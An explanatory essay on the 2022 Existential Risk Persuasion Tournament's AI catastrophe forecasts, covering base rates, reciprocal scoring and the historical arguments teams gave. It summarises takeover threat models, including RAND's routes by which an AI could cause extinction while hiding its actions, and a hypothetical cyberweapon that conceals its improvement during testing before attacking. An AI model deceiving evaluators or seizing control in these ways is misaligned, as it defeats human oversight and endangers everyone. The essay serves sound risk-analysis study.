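# Historical comparisons and base rates in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe

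## What was the tournament, and what is a reference class?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a forecasting exercise run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how they could make better ones. Its 169 participants estimated how likely various dangers were to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Some were specialists in artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, biology or climate change. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the AI specialists' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and that neither group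 shifted the other much in four months of discussion.

No AI system had ever caused a disaster on that scale, so participants could not calculate the probability from past cases. They argued partly from how AI works and partly from history, such as the record of earlier predictions about AI or of attacks on computer systems. A forecast depends a good deal on which part of history the forecaster uses as a guide, and forecasters have a few technical terms for that choice.

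### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster groups a new case with. The base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred within that set. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, used bee stings to illustrate low probabilities. He put the chance that a given person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting at around one in 50,000. Here the reference class is people in the United States, the outcome is death from a sting, and Karger's figure is the base rate.

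A forecaster who applies that figure to one particular woman in Ohio is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The inside view means reasoning from the causes at work in this case, such as whether she keeps hives, whether she is allergic, and how far she is from the nearest hospital. In practice the two overlap. If she keeps hives and has reacted badly before, a forecaster might replace "people in the United States" with "beekeepers with allergies", and the base rate would presumably go up a good deal. She belongs to both classes. People in the narrower class are more like her, but there are fewer cases to count, and no statistic settles how to weigh similarity against the number of cases.

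The problem is manageable for stings, because people die of them every year and a forecaster who keeps picking bad classes will find out. For an event that has never happened, the forecaster has neither past cases nor this feedback. The event's count is zero in any class made up only of close matches, and zero out of a handful of cases is compatible with a risk of one in ten or one in ten million. To get a number other than zero, the forecaster has to widen the class until it includes something that did happen, perhaps the extinction of other species or the harm from other technologies. Every widening depends on a judgement about which similarities matter. Careful people can disagree about that, and they won't have a series of outcomes to correct them.

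Karger conceded much of this to Rodriguez and Harris. He said that last year's lightning deaths help predict this year's, but that AI extinction has no such record. He placed some questions in between, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now, where a base rate exists but is less relevant. One tournament result hints that having a record matters. Forecasters can draw on several million years of evidence about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, and the experts and superforecasters gave practically the same figure for it, about 0.004% by 2100.

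Karger also uses "reference class" more loosely, for the known probability of an unrelated event. When he told Rodriguez that lightning kills roughly one person in 300,000, Rodriguez moved the estimate for stings to one in 70,000. Lightning is a useful yardstick for small numbers, but lightning deaths are not a set of cases that includes sting deaths. Discussions of the tournament can easily overlook this difference.

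### Who took part, and in what order

The superforecasters came from an earlier contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped found the institute, ran one programme with colleagues, and they put their top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These forecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two.

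The experts are harder to characterise. Around 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publication record and work history. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which quoted the full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes. That would tend to raise the experts' risk estimates. Karger also mentioned that the most worried specialists may have been too busy to join, which would lower the experts' estimates, and that three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks, which would leave a more worried group of superforecasters.

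Published accounts disagree about the size of each group. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there were almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and the post swapped the two numbers.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, before they could see anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in teams, with superforecasters in some and experts from all the fields in others. Next the organisers merged these into teams with both superforecasters and experts, and participants revised again. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and writing, and its members could update once more. At every stage the organisers asked for reasons as well as numbers. The tournament took place on an online platform, and participants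 communicated mostly in written comments.

Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as one on the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later counted 172 questions in the tournament. Karger has spoken of 50 to 100, presumably because a question with three dates can be counted once or three times.

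### Prizes and reciprocal scoring

The organisers offered participants money for being persuasive and for being accurate. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The institute also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, which it would award for short-range accuracy using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters can expect the best score only by stating what they believe.

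The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*, so she gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

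Scoring gives forecasters little incentive to report their true beliefs when an event is rare. Someone who believes the probability is 3% but states 0.38% loses an expected 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. And for events in 2100, few people will work harder today for a small bonus 78 years away.

The organisers used reciprocal scoring to score forecasts without waiting to see whether the events happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out the basic form in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the tournament. The method randomly divides a pool of highly accurate forecasters into separate teams. Each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, and the prediction is scored as soon as both sets are in.

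This method is meant to draw out honest views about the world, rather than guesses about colleagues, and the argument for it comes from game theory. A forecaster who cannot see the other team's answers has to work out what careful, well-informed people would conclude, and the surest way to do that is to study the question carefully herself. If everyone reasons like this, nobody gains by doing anything else. According to the proposal, other stable patterns exist, in which forecasters collude or all make the same lazy guess, and the ground rules have to make those impractical.

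The tournament used a slightly different version of the method. For each long-range question, participants gave a personal forecast, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts in that field would say. For example, a participant might put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, but predict that the superforecasters would say 0.5% and the experts 4%. If the organisers scored those two predictions against the final medians, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, the participant would do rather well. The personal forecast of 0.1% would not affect the score.

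Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people were not paid for their own long-range forecasts, which are the numbers the institute mainly reports. They were paid for predicting other people's forecasts.

Some evidence suggests that the method works over short periods. Karger and co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them questions that would soon resolve. One group had no incentive, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. Nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts many decades long. The choice of target also matters. A person paid to predict a random New Yorker's view on a technical matter might sensibly answer 50%. The method also doesn't penalise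 shared mistakes. If a whole group relied on an unsuitable reference class, a participant who saw the error would still earn most by predicting the group's answer.

### The two AI outcomes and the medians

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined two outcomes for AI. An AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is over 800 million people at the present population. AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000. The medians below, as Hadshar reports them, are the middle forecasts in each group, so a few extreme answers have little effect on them. "Experts" here means only the AI specialists.

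| Outcome | Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrinks over time as a ratio but grows in percentage points. For extinction, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' in 2030, about 37 times in 2050 and about 8 times in 2100. The difference in percentage points is almost nothing in 2030, but by 2100 it reaches 2.6 points for extinction and nearly 10 for catastrophe. Karger advises choosing the measure that suits the purpose. The ratio matters to someone multiplying the probability by a cost, and the difference in points matters to someone trying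 to bring a risk below a fixed ceiling.

The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly over whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs, which is fairly close. These ratios are not true conditional probabilities, since the median forecaster may be a different person on each question.

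The absolute levels are more doubtful than the gap. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When researchers then showed the same people eight or ten known low probabilities for comparison, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some of that drop was probably anchoring, because when the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several respondents picked the smallest one left. As of 2024 the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. In a reply to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, an institute employee expected a weaker effect among people who already had views on the subject or were used to handling probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one could substantially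 change the forecasts in the table.

### What the written rationales can show

The main evidence for why participants forecast as they did is a set of rationales, in which each team summarised its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar sorted these rationales by theme and quoted many of them by team number. They are a condensed record, since participants wrote more than five million words over the whole tournament. Karger has also cautioned that the institute's own account of the debate relies on summaries by research assistants and analysts.

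The rationales seldom show whether an argument came from a superforecaster or an expert. Typical attributions are "some team members" or "forecasters assigning higher probabilities". Team 341 is an exception, crediting "the team's AI expert" with the argument that an AI interfering with its own reward would be catastrophic for humanity. The later teams were mixed, so an unattributed argument for a low forecast could have come from either group. Some experts also held low forecasts. For extinction by 2100, the five experts who were best at reciprocal scoring had a median of 0.24%, below the 0.38% of the superforecasters as a whole, though their medians for 2030 and 2050 were higher than the superforecasters'.

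It is also hard to tell how much an argument influenced the forecasts. Team 339 called the difficulty of killing almost everyone perhaps the most common argument against extinction, but teams rarely ranked arguments this way. Team 343 listed new pathogens among the ways AI might kill on a vast scale, then doubted in brackets that anyone could build and deploy one. Its arguments for lower forecasts also include a scenario in which AI makes the planet too cold for people to live on, which clearly does not belong there. Teammates' votes decided the persuasion prizes, so participants had some reason to write what others would find useful, which may not be what determined their own forecasts.

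Formal reference classes rarely appear. Team 341 came closest to using one when it judged extinction very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but it did not say which cases it was counting or over what period. A reader could choose a class that fits the remark and calculate a probability from it, but could not attribute that probability to the team.

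## Which historical records did the lower forecasts rest on?

Participants who argued for low forecasts drew on four kinds of historical evidence: how people have survived disasters, how often predictions about AI have failed, how governments and armies have controlled dangerous technology, and how attackers have damaged computer systems. These bear on different steps that would have to happen for AI to kill nearly everyone by 2100. Someone would have to build a capable enough system, the system would have to get control of something dangerous, and almost nobody could be able to escape what it did next.

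The probabilities of the stages multiply, so a forecaster can reach a very small number without holding any extreme view. For illustration, she might give a 50% chance that the system exists in time, a 10% chance that it then gets control of something dangerous enough, and a 5% chance that it then kills nearly everyone. The product is 0.25%, below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If she halves any one of the three because of a historical record, the product halves too. The teams mostly made these arguments in words rather than numbers.

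### Human survival

People live almost everywhere on Earth and have survived a great deal, which several teams quoted by Hadshar saw as a strong reason to doubt extinction. Team 337 pointed to people's "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions" but did not list the changes. Team 344 cited the roughly two million people who live in the Sahara. It also cited uncontacted peoples, who do not rely on the wider civilisation at all and, by its estimate, number around ten thousand.

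The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors is much of the reason these cases lead to a low probability. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of the eight billion people alive would leave 8,000 survivors and would not count as extinction. On Team 344's figures, the uncontacted peoples alone number twice the threshold, so an AI that had killed everybody else would still have to find and kill more than half of them. Team 342 wrote that one fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. That may be true, but the tournament's rules would have counted the survival of a single tribe of a few hundred people as extinction.

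Some teams added that an AI would have no reason to hunt down every last person. Team 339 doubted that even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips, would search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. Team 343 did not expect an AI to exterminate raccoons, because they "pose little to no threat", and thought the same would be true of people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea.

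Team 336 expected people to fight back as well as hide. An AI planning to kill everyone would first need semiconductor supplies, mines and robot factories. The team thought the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and several other countries would probably try to stop it while it was acquiring them.

Past disasters form a true reference class. A forecaster can list plagues, famines, wars and eruptions and count how many reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. None has in recorded history. But any surviving species would find no extinctions in its own past, because nobody would be left to count one. The result also depends on the period chosen. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic research on the subject, notes that the planet has gone through cataclysms that might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. And none of the disasters on the list could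 think, so a plague could not respond to an island closing its harbour by looking for another way in.

Team 343's raccoon example is an analogy based on one animal that does well alongside a more intelligent species, so it can't provide a base rate. An analogy with the dodo, which humans drove to extinction, would support the opposite conclusion.

The argument about remote places also has little bearing on AI catastrophe, because an AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching places like the Sahara. Team 341 did apply the argument from logistics to this smaller disaster, which it called very improbable "based on the base rate", but again it didn't name the cases. The survival record therefore helps explain why both groups put the probability of extinction well below that of catastrophe, but it gives much less reason for a low forecast of catastrophe itself.

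Other participants replied that past disasters are a poor guide to what an advanced AI could do. Some forecasters in Team 338 expected it to develop technologies that nobody has yet thought of, and doubted that it would need to hunt anyone down. An AI with the goal of preventing metal from corroding might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, regardless of the effect on living things, and living in a remote place would be no protection. Team 342 imagined several AI systems fighting over the future and wiping out humans as a by-product.

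This reply answers the argument from raccoons well, since that argument only concerns deliberate killing. It is less convincing as an answer to the whole survival record, because it depends on an AI being able to alter a planet's atmosphere despite the resistance of everyone living there. A forecaster who doubts that such an AI will exist this century has no reason to accept the reply.

### How hard would extinction be for a hostile AI?

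Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later examined the survival argument weapon by weapon. One of them, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. The tournament teams had given much the same reasons. The researchers then tried to disprove their hypothesis, considering only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

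They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the radiation could not cover all usable farmland. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough either, because people could move towards the poles.

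Pathogens worried the researchers more. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, the difficulty the tournament teams had raised.

The researchers also found a method that avoids this difficulty. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable and kill everyone, including people in the Sahara. The AI would have to arrange the production without international monitors noticing.

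According to Vermeer, an AI could succeed only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuaded people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after the society that supported it had collapsed. The researchers also think that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. This counts somewhat against the oxygen example, although removing oxygen was not among the three kinds of threat they studied.

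The analysis supports the tournament's sceptics on how difficult extinction would be, but it does not support the researchers' opening hypothesis, since they found two routes that might work. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally, but he gives no probability. His argument is mostly an inside view based on the properties of warheads, germs and gases, and he discusses past plagues only briefly.

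In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that an advanced AI need not keep to the three methods that RAND researchers considered. It also argued that the researchers had used the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom need to kill many people to take control. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control of humanity in a similar way could then kill everyone by whatever means it chose.

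The calculation uses only one case, Rotterdam, and leaves out the German army that had already invaded the country. In a comment under the reply, a defender of its argument added that an AI in control would have billions of years and no need to hurry, but that timescale is little help in forecasting the risk by 2100. Another reader complained that the reply contained no concrete plan for killing everyone. The point about control is still sound, because an army can kill a disarmed population far more easily than one it has to fight.

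If people would let an AI get that far, arguments about the remoteness of villages lose much of their force.

### Failed predictions about AI

AI can't cause a catastrophe by 2100 unless someone builds a sufficiently powerful system by then, and many participants had doubts about that. They usually framed this as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. The historical record here consists of earlier predictions about when AI would reach some level of ability. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects what the teams wrote about those predictions.

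Team 336 mentioned "previous bold claims on impending AGI" that had come to nothing, and gave the example of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer known for predicting when future technologies will arrive. Team 337 linked to a list of his forecasts for 2019 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and to another list of past predictions about AI. It also relayed an argument that Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, had been too optimistic about technology, but added that predictions do not always err in this direction. Team 340 thought that AI experts and enthusiasts had shown "extreme optimism", and advised treating all expert forecasts with skepticism.

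Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, encountered the same attitude in discussions. In an account that a reader quoted in a comment on one of Hadshar's posts, he said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was "the same kind of hype that led to prior disappointments with AI". He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through headlines or reports for laymen would have seen 75 years of overstatement, with AI always seeming about 30 years away.

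McCluskey believed that the field had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it. He admitted that this would be unusual for any industry, and he couldn't get the sceptics to look closely enough to understand his reasons. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the person came to think that the problem might be solvable. This is one participant's impression of what others were thinking, but it fits what the teams wrote.

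If people who announce that AGI is near have nearly always been wrong, a forecaster should expect it later than they predict, which leaves fewer years before 2100 in which AI could do the damage. The superforecasters did expect later dates than the AI specialists. The tournament asked when a single system would pass a set of four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060, and the specialists' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked about a stronger form of AGI, in which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or change the world as deeply. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the specialists gave it 20%.

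Superforecasters' views on when AGI would arrive were not very settled. In the same survey, about 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, which is nearly the same date.

Among the superforecasters who answered the survey, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that doubts about when AGI would arrive lowered the superforecasters' figure by a factor of four or five, and that most of them would have called extinction very unlikely even without those doubts.

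One advantage of dated predictions as a reference class is that anyone can collect them, wait for the date and mark each one right or wrong. The resulting base rate is the share of AI predictions that came true on time. A forecast for 2019 that comes true in 2035 therefore counts as a failure, although a delay of 16 years makes little difference to the tournament's question about 2100. To apply the record to that question, a forecaster needs to know how late the predictions were, but the teams wrote mainly about whether they had failed.

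Another problem with counting failures is that until the first AGI exists, every prediction that it would exist by now has failed. The record will look just as bad in the last year before AGI as it did in 1970, so a forecaster cannot tell from the failures alone how close AGI is. The failures are still a reason to distrust confident people. Team 342 used the record in this way when it reported that two forecasters advised against putting much weight on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, because they thought he was overconfident and had often been wrong. The team also argued that a field without real experts should give less weight to those who expect AGI soon, but a lack of experts is just as much a reason to doubt those who expect it late.

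Participants with higher forecasts replied that past hype does not make the present case hype. Team 343 noted that AI researchers had recently been reaching milestones earlier than expected, and that they often set themselves tasks that looked impossible and completed them within a decade or two. Team 341 said the disagreement was about which period to use. Forecasters who expected AGI soon projected from the models of the previous year or two, while the others looked back over about 75 years of optimistic predictions. The longer period offers more cases, but most involve methods researchers had abandoned by 2022. Recent models are closer to the technology in question, but progress over such a short period is much easier to mistake for a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress on the questions that have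 since resolved.

### Control over dangerous technology

Some participants doubted that anyone would give AGI access to weapons, even if it arrived. One member of Team 344 wrote, "I just don't see AI being given enough control over anything dangerous enough". Someone on Team 338 predicted that a human would always remain in the loop. Members of Team 341 with lower forecasts expected people to recognise the risks early enough to prevent many of the imagined disasters.

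Nuclear weapons were the usual example. The teams mostly made predictions about them, saying that nobody would hand them over to AI, but their confidence presumably rested partly on the fact that governments have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have kept humans in charge of the decision to launch them. Team 344 expected this to continue because nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays, so a machine's speed would bring no benefit, while a machine that misread its sensors could start a war by mistake.

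The argument for lower forecasts also relied on regulation. The optimists in Team 337 thought that rules and controls would develop if AI became a risk. A member of Team 341 suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws to make research safer, for example by forbidding anyone to train AI systems to "optimize humans". The teams did not say which earlier technologies they had in mind. Aviation and medicines would be natural examples, and in both, many of the rules came after accidents that had killed people. Making rules this way is reasonable for aircraft but works less well if the first accident is enormous, and Team 336 warned that with very powerful systems people may not get many chances.

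Team 339 saw "a tendency to under-forecast 'defense'" when a situation is highly uncertain and has no base rate. A forecaster can easily picture an attack in detail and forget that the people under attack will respond. The team cited the growing interest in AI safety as a sign that defences would improve. Team 342 argued that AI might help to design biological weapons but also countermeasures, and that armies were already developing weapons against small drones. It acknowledged, though, that the anti-drone weapons were several years behind the drones and that vaccines would take time to produce in large quantities.

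Team 339's remark about defence is a claim about a bias. Researchers could test it by collecting many old forecasts about attacks and checking whether the damage was usually smaller than predicted. The team did not cite any such study, so its warning is plausible, but a forecaster cannot tell from it whether to cut her estimate by a tenth or by nine tenths.

Other participants thought that people would give up control willingly to save effort. Team 339, which had made the point about defence, also recorded the argument that in a world with advanced AI, people would hand over responsibility "for efficiency and convenience" until AI was making decisions about the systems they depend on to survive. Each small transfer would look sensible by itself, so no government would have to decide to put a machine in charge.

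Team 338 applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons and contradicted Team 344. It wrote that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, which would lead them to give AI a larger role in the decision. They might do so believing that AI was less likely than a person to launch by mistake, when in fact it was more likely. A forecaster in Team 337 added that armed forces tend to adopt new technologies early, overrate their own abilities and often fail to understand what they have adopted. The pessimists in that team did not seem to think regulation was possible.

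The two teams were partly addressing different questions. Team 344 was right that no computer can shorten a missile's flight. But a government has only that flight time to decide whether a warning is real, so a faster assessment would be very useful. This makes Team 338's prediction about what armies will want rather convincing. It does not show that armies will also give up the final decision, and the record since 1945 supports Team 344 on that narrower question.

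The control of nuclear weapons is evidence about AI only by analogy. It is the history of one technology, and a warhead has no goals and cannot persuade people. The teams did not try to build a proper reference class. A researcher could do so by listing dangerous technologies and counting how many escaped control, but she would first have to define "dangerous" and "escape".

The superforecasters' other answers also suggest that they did not find the nuclear record especially comforting. Their median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4%, nearly twice their median for an AI catastrophe. That 4% covers both failures of nuclear controls and deliberate war, so it weakens the reassurance in the argument that people will control AI as well as they have controlled nuclear weapons.

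### Attacks on computer systems

Only one team seems to have given much weight to the fourth record. Team 341 wrote that "evolutionary theory and the history of attacks on computer systems" both imply that AGI will develop more slowly than expected, and that attackers may at times even reverse its development. The mention of evolution presumably refers to parasites and predators, which tend to appear wherever there is something worth exploiting, as an AGI would be. The team expected attacks from governments, protesters, ordinary criminals and people who wanted the computing power to mine cryptocurrency. It also thought that AGI systems might attack each other.

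The team also explained why such systems would be hard to protect. Developers train them on more data than anyone can inspect, so an attacker can plant misleading examples, a technique known as data poisoning. Researchers had already demonstrated it against image and speech recognition systems, among others. An AGI housed in one server farm would be open to sabotage or bombing, while one spread across many sites would be slower to detect an attack and repair the damage.

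Like the failed predictions, this argument lowers the forecast by moving AGI to a later date. It also gives a cause for the delay, while the record of predictions shows only that they tended to be too early. A forecaster who uses both risks counting the same delay twice, since earlier predictions may have failed partly because forecasters overlooked obstacles of this kind.

Attacks on computers are numerous and easy to count, but a base rate also needs an outcome. The outcome here would be a technology that attackers held back or forced into retreat, and Team 341 named no example. If anything, the familiar history suggests the opposite, since people have kept buying computers and connecting them to each other despite decades of criminal break-ins. Demonstrations of data poisoning show that the attack works, but not that it can slow down a whole field. Team 341 therefore used the record of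 attacks as an analogy rather than a base rate.

In the rationales that Hadshar quotes, no forecaster answers this argument directly, but Team 341 also recorded an argument from the same history for a higher forecast. An AI that kept improving itself might take over important infrastructure "by simply hacking into human-built software". If computer systems are as easy to break into as the team believed, an AI could be the attacker as well as the target. Attacks may slow developers down at first, and weak security may help the finished system later. In that case, the delay would matter a lot to a forecast for 2030 but little to one for 2100.

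## Which historical records did the higher forecasts rest on?

Participants who argued for higher forecasts also appealed to history. The teams quoted by Hadshar cited the growth of computing power and AI systems that had exceeded predictions, both of which bear on how soon advanced AI will arrive. They also cited supply chain failures during the COVID-19 pandemic as a sign of how an AI might kill people, and companies that put profit before safety as a reason to expect weak precautions. They used armies' habit of adopting technology they poorly understand to support both of these points.

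### Growth in computing power

Some members of Team 337 looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years and argued that even a fraction of that rate would make computers far more powerful within a couple of decades. They probably chose 78 years because that was the time left until 2100. The period began in 1944, when engineers were building the first electronic computers. Team 336 thought its most plausible high forecasts were those based on exponential growth continuing for the next century, perhaps with the help of quantum computers.

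This record is long and well measured, but extending it only predicts how much computing power will be available, and a forecaster still has to estimate how much AGI needs. Team 338 recorded one guess that another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, would soon produce AI that could speed up its own development. If computing power doubled every two years, 5 orders of magnitude would take about 33 years and 15 would take about 100, so the date would fall between 2055 and 2122. If it doubled every year, the date would fall between 2039 and 2072. The historical record helps forecasters estimate the doubling time, but more of the uncertainty comes from the guess about how much computing power is needed.

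Participants with lower forecasts doubted that any amount of computing power would be enough for AGI. Team 342 reported some experts' view that deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, has limits that more computing power and data cannot overcome. Team 340 thought that AGI would need at least one new paradigm, but Team 343 cited the "scaling hypothesis", which holds that no further theoretical breakthroughs are necessary. The growth in computing power since 1944 is compatible with both views. In the rationales on timelines that Hadshar collected, Team 336 sensibly noted that a forecaster who expects such barriers should still assign a fair amount of probability to being wrong.

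### AI results that beat predictions

The evidence for the scaling hypothesis was much more recent. Team 343 pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. The team saw this as an ability that the smaller GPT-2 had lacked, and expected still larger models to gain more new abilities, up to general intelligence. A member of Team 344 listed four systems from Google and its sister company DeepMind: the language model PaLM; Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training in mathematics and science; AlphaCode, which writes programs; and Imagen, which generates images. This forecaster thought that most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022.

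That claim is hard to check because nobody had asked the researchers of 2012 for their predictions. Team 344 also cited a contest that collected predictions in advance. In August 2021 a research group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, how well the best AI systems would do on four tests in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in*, by the researcher whose group ran the contest, gives the first year's results.

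| Test | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% in 2021. Forecasters expected it to roughly double by 2022, but it rose sevenfold, to 50.3%. Some of them complained that Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty they could express. Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that the organiser paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, faced no such limit and still gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, so the website's limit doesn't explain the miss. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI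 systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, four years after the MATH result.

Team 344 also took the contest's results as a sign that safety research was falling behind. Forecasters had underestimated progress on three tests but overestimated it on the altered images, the test closest to safety. The team called this an "isolated, but illustrative" data point, which is about right. The shortfall was under four percentage points on one test in one year, and a system that can't be fooled by altered images might still be dangerous in other ways.

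The team also double-counted some evidence. Minerva and the contest's biggest surprise are the same event, because the surprise was Minerva's 50.3% score on MATH, which Google published on the day the forecast closed. Minerva was also built from PaLM.

People also remember surprises better than disappointments. A reader of the contest report suggested a fairer method, which is to take many tests and measure how fast scores rose after each one came out. On a language test called LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Such cases would form a true reference class, with an outcome that anyone could measure. Forecasters could still use it only to predict test scores, and Team 343 itself cautioned that progress in particular domains "is not the same as AGI".

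Team 341 relied on predicted dates that had moved closer. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years earlier during 2022. The team added that AI researchers' own estimate had fallen from 45 years away in 2016 to 37 years away in 2022. But six years had passed between those estimates, so the researchers' predicted date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

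### Armies, supply chains and companies

One forecaster in Team 337, who distrusted armed forces with new technology, concluded that the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was rising, especially through non-Western militaries that "may not have taken to heart movies like Terminator and Wargames". The rationale cites no actual incident. In a well-known case from 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The case supports the forecaster's distrust, because the Soviet military had deployed a system it did not fully understand. It also supports the opposing view, because the officer on duty judged the warning to be a false alarm and kept the error from spreading.

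Team 341 described an imaginary cyberweapon called "Stuxnet II", after the real computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. In the story, a military project with lax safety rules trains the program to seize industrial control systems and start a nuclear war. The program passes its test, hides how much it has improved, and then decides to prove itself in a real attack on May 1, under cover of the holiday parades. The original Stuxnet is a precedent for governments building cyberweapons, but not for a weapon deciding on its own when to attack.

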